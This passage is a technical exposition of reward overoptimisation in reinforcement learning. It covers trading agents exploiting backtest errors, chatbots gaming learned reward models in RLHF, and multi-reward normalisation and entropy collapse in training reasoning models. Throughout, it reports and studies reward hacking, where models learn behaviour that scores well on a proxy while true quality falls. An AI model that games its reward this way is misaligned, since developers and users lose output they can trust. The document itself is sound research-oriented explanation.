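An error in the simulation also affects both halves of every split. Lin and colleagues let every strategy trade at the same closing price it used to make its decision. With a one-day delay, the return from buying recent winners fell from 308% to 215%, which is less than buy-and-hold. Their list also contains only companies that traded throughout 2016–2026, and they added 38 of the 103 during the test period. Leaving out companies that failed makes all the returns too high. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that one strategy can also have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

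Training can make such errors worse, because an agent earns reward for exploiting them. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists this as a key risk of reinforcement learning in trading. Exploiting the errors is a form of reward hacking in which simulated profit is the proxy reward.

Replayed prices also don't respond to the agent's own trades. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which sellers offer 200 shares each at $585.94, $585.98 and $586.10, and 300 shares at $586.89. A simple backtest might let an agent buy 800 shares at $585.94. In the real market, it would pay an average of about $586.23, or $230 more, and leave only more expensive offers for the next buyer. An agent trained on replayed prices can learn to exploit patterns that its own orders would eliminate in a real market.

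The alternative is a simulated market where other traders react to the agent. In one simulator, *ABIDES* (2019), a single purchase moved the price, and larger purchases moved it further. But Balch and colleagues caution that it is unclear how realistic these markets are, and an agent could overfit to the simulated traders instead. Trading with small amounts of real money would expose some errors about costs and timing, but it wouldn't show how the market responds to large orders.

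## Language models trained against learned reward scores

A backtest measures profit on past prices, but no program can compute how helpful a chatbot's answer is. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), replaces hand-written reward terms with a learned score.

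Training a chatbot against a learned reward model can fail at two stages. First, the reward model can overfit the human comparisons it learned from, so that it predicts new ones badly. Later, the chatbot can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call overoptimisation. This can happen even if the reward model predicts new comparisons well, because training moves the chatbot towards answers unlike the ones people compared.

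### From comparisons to a reward

A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to repair rewards, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other.

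Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

The chatbot is the policy in the next stage, and its usual objective is

average score − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

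where π₀ is the chatbot before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot has moved. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the chatbot now gives. If nothing has changed, it is 0. If the chatbot now always gives an answer that it used to give 10% of the time, it is log 10, or about 2.3.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

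### Overfitting a single comparison

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace reward model overfitting to answers that appear in very few comparisons. In their example, answer A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison with A.

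If C wins, the loss on that comparison is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.007 when C leads by 5 points and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. A bigger lead always lowers the loss, so the reward model's estimate of C's lead keeps growing throughout training. A chatbot that fully optimises this reward will always give answer C, which is worth nothing. Even if A wins, the reward model is overconfident, because it becomes almost certain of a preference that holds 73% of the time.

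The KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward score but can't detect the error. Suppose the chatbot starts by giving each of three answers a third of the time, and the reward model scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 6. Under the penalised objective, the best policy gives each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r/λ). With λ = 1, the chatbot gives the good answer, A, less than 1% of the time. With λ = 10, it gives A 28% of the time, which is still less than the third it started with.

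Stopping early helps more here. Zhu and colleagues show that one gradient step from equal scores ranks the answers by wins minus losses. Even if C wins its one comparison, its net total is 1 and A's is about 461, so A still ranks first. This may explain why developers often train reward models for just one pass through the data. But a single step can leave the scores far from their true values.

Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the reward model. Each comparison starts with a label y of 1 or 0, and after every pass the method updates it:

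y ← (1 − β) y + β · (the model's predicted probability)

With β = 0.7, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. For a common pair, the scores adapt to the data before the labels move much. For a rare pair, the label drifts towards 0.5 first, so the scores stay close together and the reward model's prediction stays near 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using labels from a larger reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing, the loss on held-out data kept falling. A chatbot trained against the ordinary reward model began to lose true reward after a few thousand steps, while one trained against the smoothed model kept improving.

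The method's theory is less complete than these results suggest. It requires the labels of common pairs to change very little throughout training, but a β of 0.7 changes them a lot in one pass. In the idealised version, the scores and labels stop changing only when every pair is tied, so smoothing for too long would erase what the reward model had learned. The implementation also restored the best checkpoint after each pass, which is a form of early stopping.

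### How the true score rises and falls

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

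The proxy's score kept rising with more optimisation, but the gold score rose and then fell. One example from the experiments is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for which the selected answer changed under best-of-n sampling.

| Answers sampled | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused remark about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
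| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 answers to choose from, the proxy did not select the correct one. The gold model also made a mistake when it rated the pothole answer above the sponge answer. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from its source of labels, but does not measure any mismatch between those labels and what people want. Scores for single questions also vary much more than the averages.

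The optimizer's curse explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around 0, then

expected true score = proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an average true score of 1. But under this formula the true score still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall in true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

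### Locating the peak

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with two curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is 0 at the start:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. Each curve peaks where its slope is 0. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height, but it is the distance.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

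The next table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 for both curves, with β = 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | −6.3 | 0 |

The best-of-n peak at a KL divergence of 4 corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the chatbot and to overoptimise it. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods, and a safe limit for one may be wrong for the other.

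The reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If β is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the best KL divergence drops from 7.4 to 3.8. A developer who slightly underestimated β could train to nearly twice the best KL divergence, although the reduction in reward would be modest because the curve is fairly flat near its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to its start, where its slope is infinite.

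Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at about the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. The held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 comparisons.

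### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain over the starting chatbot is at most

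σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting chatbot can't raise this limit.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √log M. This fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies but no better for the smallest, where both explained about 99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

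The best gain therefore grows slowly with the amount of data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. If the gain is proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data allows about twice the KL divergence and raises the best gain by about 40%.

The theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why quality then falls. In the proofs, the proxy gives each answer its correct expected reward given the data, so optimising it further never does harm on average, whereas a trained reward model can be wrong in ways the data don't justify. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a chatbot, so they haven't tested the rule on reinforcement learning.

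### Several reward models at once

Developers often combine several reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other text-quality measures as a proxy for true quality.

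When the researchers trained on either reward alone, true quality rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to true quality as a function of both rewards, and the surface's highest point differed from the two separate proxy points.

Correlation between the rewards can produce such a shift. In an invented example, true quality is 4x + 4y − x² − y², where x and y are the two scores, and it peaks at 8 when both scores are 2. If training on x alone also raises y by half as much, quality becomes 6x − 1.25x², which peaks at x = 2.4. By symmetry, training on y alone also gives 2.4. A developer who used these two results as targets would get a quality of 7.7 instead of 8.

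Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with constraints. Their most successful version keeps the chatbot as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. It learns the weights much as constrained robots learn a collision penalty, but a weight can become negative, which pushes an excessive score back down.

Both this version and one that only required each reward to reach its target did better than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over as many runs as they used to find the proxy points. The constrained chatbot also stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Fixed weights suit one training length because they don't change when a reward passes its useful range.

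Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the method depends on measuring true quality well. Finding the targets normally takes several training runs, but a search that adjusted them within a single run also did well. That search may have started close to a good answer, because there were only two rewards and a narrow range of sensible targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the constrained approach to a learned reward model. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most cautious result.

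### When different rewards give the same signal

A sum of rewards can also lose information inside the learning algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which developers widely use for reasoning models, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer the advantage

A = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show how this affects two rewards, such as 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. The table shows the advantages for groups of two answers.

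| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or on both, while GDPO doubles the advantage when it scores higher on both. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps these differences.

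Separate normalisation can also distinguish answers with the same total. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the fourth is neither correct nor well formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each well-formatted one, because only one answer is correct while two are well formatted. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, GRPO's advantages depend only on the weighted sum of the rewards, while separately normalised advantages depend on each reward.

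Whether this is an improvement depends on what the designer wants. Equal weights imply that a correct answer and a well-formatted one are equally good, and GRPO treats them that way. GDPO favours whichever success is rarer in the group. This helps if the rarer one is also more important, as correctness usually is, but GDPO would favour formatting if that were rarer.

GDPO can't separate every tie either. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They state that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but by their formula each answer's advantages on the two rewards sum to zero.

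Normalising the sum can also cancel a reward's weight. If every answer in a group fails the main task, the scores differ only by a minor bonus, and scores of 0 and 0.01 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this problem with a potential-based bonus, a kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonus added little to the total return but dominated the advantages, and training collapsed at every weight tested over a tenfold range. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so a reward with a small weight stays small relative to the others.

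However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's updates become noisier as the rewards within a group get closer together. Normalising each reward separately means dividing it by its own spread, which could amplify the noise in any reward that hardly varies.

### How well separate normalisation works

Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on maths problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

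| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but all the models were less accurate after training than before. They learned the easy reward first, reaching nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. With GRPO, the smallest model's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

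Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving the length point only for correct answers helped more. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy, above its original level, and 12.3% of its responses were too long. The same model trained with GRPO reached 53.3%. The choice of how to combine the rewards therefore mattered about as much as the normalisation.

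The simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division, failed in a test where a model learned to call software tools. The model was about as accurate as with ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% for GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

An independent comparison found less benefit from GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models with a seven-part reward and tested them on four benchmarks. GDPO's average was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest, a 7-billion-parameter model.

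CorrGRPO keeps the summed reward but changes the divisor. The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of rewards, so the reward with the largest numerical range can determine almost all of it. In one example, a single reward accounts for 91% of the total. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead, which don't depend on each reward's scale, and its averages were 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. Rewards with a large range still dominate the sum, so the designer has to choose their weights carefully.

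### Penalties, ensembles, constraints and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty made the chatbot stop moving sooner. At the same KL divergence, a chatbot trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

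Later work suggests that other methods can do better than the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The KL penalty worked reasonably well, and sometimes better when the researchers periodically replaced the reference model π₀ with the current chatbot. Penalising large gradients instead of KL divergence gave the best results overall, especially with weak reward models, but replacing the reference was slightly better with the strongest reward model. The best method may therefore depend on how accurate the reward model is.

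Early stopping needs a sign that answer quality has started to fall, and the reward model's score can't provide one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers higher than those from training with a KL penalty. A penalty restricts the chatbot throughout training, including while the reward model's scores still reflect answer quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends checking the final system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts.

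Ensembles are meant to correct the score itself. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, so that an answer scored well only if the models broadly agreed. With PPO, this always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. However, a 2023 paper on ensembles, which Aouad and colleagues cite, concludes in its title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, just as the robots' cost critics can. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a single reward model to be cautious, by having it score the chatbot's answers low while still fitting the human comparisons.

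Constraints are most useful when there are several rewards, because each can have its own limit. They have also worked on models larger than GPT-2, with several billion parameters. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective in such models while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. These thresholds guarantee a minimum for each secondary objective, but a developer would also need an upper limit on the main objective to stop it from passing its proxy point.

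Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026, and relies on other models as judges. The general pattern of improvement followed by decline has held up since 2022, but the ranking of the remedies is much less certain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the decline at high KL divergence as inevitable with an imperfect proxy.

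Unlike these remedies, collecting fresh comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model adds information about the answers the chatbot has learned to give. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the peak of 1.36 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round also requires people to compare a new set of answers.

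## Reasoning models trained for thousands of steps on checkable problems

For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A model can exploit a checker less easily than a reward model. But long training can make its answers less varied, fit it to mistakes in the answer key, or leave it with nothing to learn from.

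### One GRPO update

Developers often train these models with GRPO, the method whose handling of several rewards came up in the previous section. One update has four steps:

1. For each problem in a batch, the model samples a group of g answers.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
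4. The algorithm makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.54. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so training also reinforces any detours in a correct answer.

A limit borrowed from PPO keeps the changes small. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The algorithm maximises

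min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by raising a token's probability more than 20% in one round, or by lowering it more than 20%.

Rewarding successes also concentrates probability on whichever success was already common. Suppose a model tries method A on 30% of its attempts at a problem and method B on 3%. Both give the correct answer, and the other 67% of attempts fail. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per method, the average update to a score is the method's probability times its reward minus the average reward:

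A: 0.30 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.201

B: 0.03 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.020

A gets an update ten times as large because the model samples it ten times as often. After one step of size 1, A has a probability of 39% and B 3.3%, so A is now about 12 times as likely as B, up from 10 times. This ratio keeps growing as long as the model still makes mistakes. Entropy falls even though B is just as correct as A, and the model may now fail other problems that only B can solve.

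### When all the answers in a group agree

If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens. If a share m of a group's answers is correct, the variance of its rewards is m(1 − m), or m − m². When each answer is correct with probability p, m averages p and m² averages p² + p(1 − p)/g. The average variance is therefore

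p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

The chance that all g answers get the same reward is pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. For groups of eight:

| Chance of a correct answer, p | Average reward variance | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.017 | 85% |
| 8.3% | 0.067 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.140 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.079 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.009 | 92% |

The model learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time. Larger groups of answers help with hard problems, but doubling the group size from eight to 16 only halves the success rate p at which half of the groups carry no signal, from 8.3% to 4.2%.

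The variance formula applies before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Afterward, the squared advantages in any mixed group have the same sum, so a group with one success among eight has as much weight in the update as a group with four. The last column of the table is therefore the better guide to how much the model can still learn with ordinary GRPO.

An average success rate can hide a lack of training signal. If a model always solves half of its training problems and never solves the rest, its average is 50%, but no group of answers provides any signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples more problems to fill the batch. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still can't learn from problems it never solves.

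### Three weeks of training for a small model

As probability concentrates, a model's sampled answers become more alike, and more groups contain only answers that agree. Researchers call a steep early fall in entropy an entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, tested several ways to prevent it while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

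The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks. The report also mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but the GPU-hours are a safer measure of length because that step count is hard to reconcile with three weeks of training. Even 100,000 steps would leave 18 seconds per step for the model to write about 4,000 answers of up to 8,000 tokens each.

The NVIDIA team found that raising the sampling temperature made entropy higher at the start of training but didn't stop its steady decline. The temperature T divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens before it samples one, so a higher T makes the choice more random. At T = 1.2, a token with a probability of 90% falls to about 86% if there is one alternative. Entropy probably still declined because training can cancel this effect by widening the gaps between the scores. Once the gaps have grown by 20%,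 sampling at T = 1.2 is exactly as predictable as sampling at T = 1 was before.

The delay still helped. At a temperature of 0.6, training became unstable early, and the reward and AIME scores fell. At 1.2, the reward started lower but overtook that of the 0.6 run. The higher temperature also worked better late in training, when the model was already strong.

The team combined it with three other remedies:

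- **A higher upper clipping limit.** With ε = 0.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% reaches 100% before it meets the limit. Ordinary clipping therefore mostly holds back rare tokens. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2 and raised the upper one to 0.4, which slowed the loss of entropy and gave the best validation scores.
- **A small KL penalty.** It discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, as in the previous section, but with a weight of only 0.0001. Some developers of reasoning models had dropped the penalty because these models need to change a lot. The NVIDIA team found it useful because their starting model could already reason well.
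- **Resets of the reference model.** As the model changes, the penalty can come to dominate the objective and shrink the updates. The team periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's running averages. Unlike the resets of control agents, this leaves the trained network's weights alone.

More entropy didn't always help. Tightening the lower clipping limit to 0.1 preserved more of it, but the model learned less.

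The project took eight consecutive runs. When the team simply extended the first, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset let training continue. The third run ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the next two runs penalised answers that didn't end properly. Later runs used larger groups and then allowed longer answers. Because so much changed between runs, the contribution of the resets alone is hard to judge.

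The final model gained 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles over the starting model. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The team decided when to intervene by watching a validation set drawn partly from the same benchmarks, so the final scores are probably a little too high.

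Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, also delayed the collapse. They stored groups of answers and trained on them again, but only if the model hadn't changed much since writing them. Reusing data can therefore help a language model, as long as the training method filters out stale answers.

### Solving problems more often, but fewer of them

The NVIDIA team measured the chance that a single answer is correct, or the average score of one answer. Another measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and compute

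1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of 20, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 76%.

A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@k for large k. For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts, and the trained model solves the first on 90% but never solves the second.

| k | Original model | Trained model |
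|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on maths, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts.

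They also found that over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a school maths benchmark, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. The same pattern appeared on coding problems, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

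The evidence is mixed for the conclusion that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. The original model could also solve nearly all the problems solved after training, which supports the conclusion. But the test of whether it would have written the same solutions used only two problems.

These findings are compatible with the gains in *Scaling Up RL*, since a model can become much more reliable without solving any new problems. The results for the KL penalty do conflict, however. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty with a weight of 0.001, ten times the NVIDIA team's, and found a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128, so a penalty that stabilises training doesn't necessarily preserve the range of problems a model can solve.

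The narrowing is not inevitable. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO on carefully checked data, and it beat the original model at every k they tested. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also contradicts Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Yue and colleagues studied models and training lengths from early 2025, and they suggest that longer training or better exploration might change the result.

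### Training on wrong answers

The accuracy of an RLVR reward depends on its answer key. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the data behind that claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. They removed these and compared training on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels, with training on clean data.

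Average accuracy on the test benchmarks improved until about step 600 with clean data, but with only wrong labels it peaked near step 200 and then declined. At 64 problems per step, one pass through the wrongly labelled problems takes about 200 steps, so the decline began roughly when the model started repeating problems. This timing is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it.

After 600 training steps, the model trained on wrong labels was 9.0% less accurate than the one trained on correct labels on the maths benchmark MATH-500, and 10.0% less accurate on AIME. Some of this gap comes from overtraining, since the model trained on wrong labels had peaked long before step 600. Accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with a loss of about 1.5% when one label in ten was wrong.

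The wrong labels were mistakes that the original model had made, so it was already inclined to give those answers. The run trained on them was worse than the run trained on clean data, but choosing by reward alone would have favored it, because its average training reward was about 2.5 times as high. Its entropy was also 9% lower.

With half the labels wrong, five improved algorithms, including DAPO, did about as well as plain GRPO trained on the same data, and 3.1% to 7.3% worse than GRPO trained on clean data. Preserving entropy gives the model more varied answers to learn from, but the model is still rewarded for answers that match the wrong labels.

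Real errors in training data similarly reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than models trained on the originals.

### Too much supervised training beforehand

Developers usually train a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and they tend to pick the supervised checkpoint with the highest pass@1. Aphale and Liu tested this practice with a 3-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family. They saved copies of the model after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through 5,000 worked examples, then trained each one with GRPO for 400 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

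| Supervised passes | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint that looked best before GRPO gave the worst results afterwards, but the size of the effect is less certain. The fourth column comes from tests during training with 20 answers per problem, and the last column comes from a more thorough test with 128. The gap between the first and last checkpoints is 32.5 points in the fourth column but only 4.4 in the last column. In the thorough test, all five checkpoints also had a lower pass@10 after GRPO than before it.

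In one run, pass@1 for the most heavily trained checkpoint fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. Aphale and Liu blame the loss of entropy. At 2%, about 85% of groups of eight carry no signal. This explains why the model didn't recover, but not why pass@1 fell in the first place, because groups without a signal don't change the model.

Extra supervised training didn't harm a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters. Its pass@1 was 35% or more before GRPO, well above the level at which most groups contain only answers with the same reward, and all four of its checkpoints improved slightly. Extra supervised training therefore seems to be dangerous mainly for models that start with a low success rate, although this is based on only two models.

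### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on a single maths problem kept getting more accurate on other problems after it had learned to solve that one. This differs from the usual pattern of overfitting.

When all the answers in a group agree, their advantages are zero, but learning can continue because a model that seems to have mastered a problem usually still makes occasional mistakes. Suppose each batch contains 64 groups of 16 answers to the same problem, and the model is right 99.9% of the time. On average, one group per batch will still contain a wrong answer. Because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.75, compared with 0.25 for each correct one, so a rare mistake can produce a strong update.

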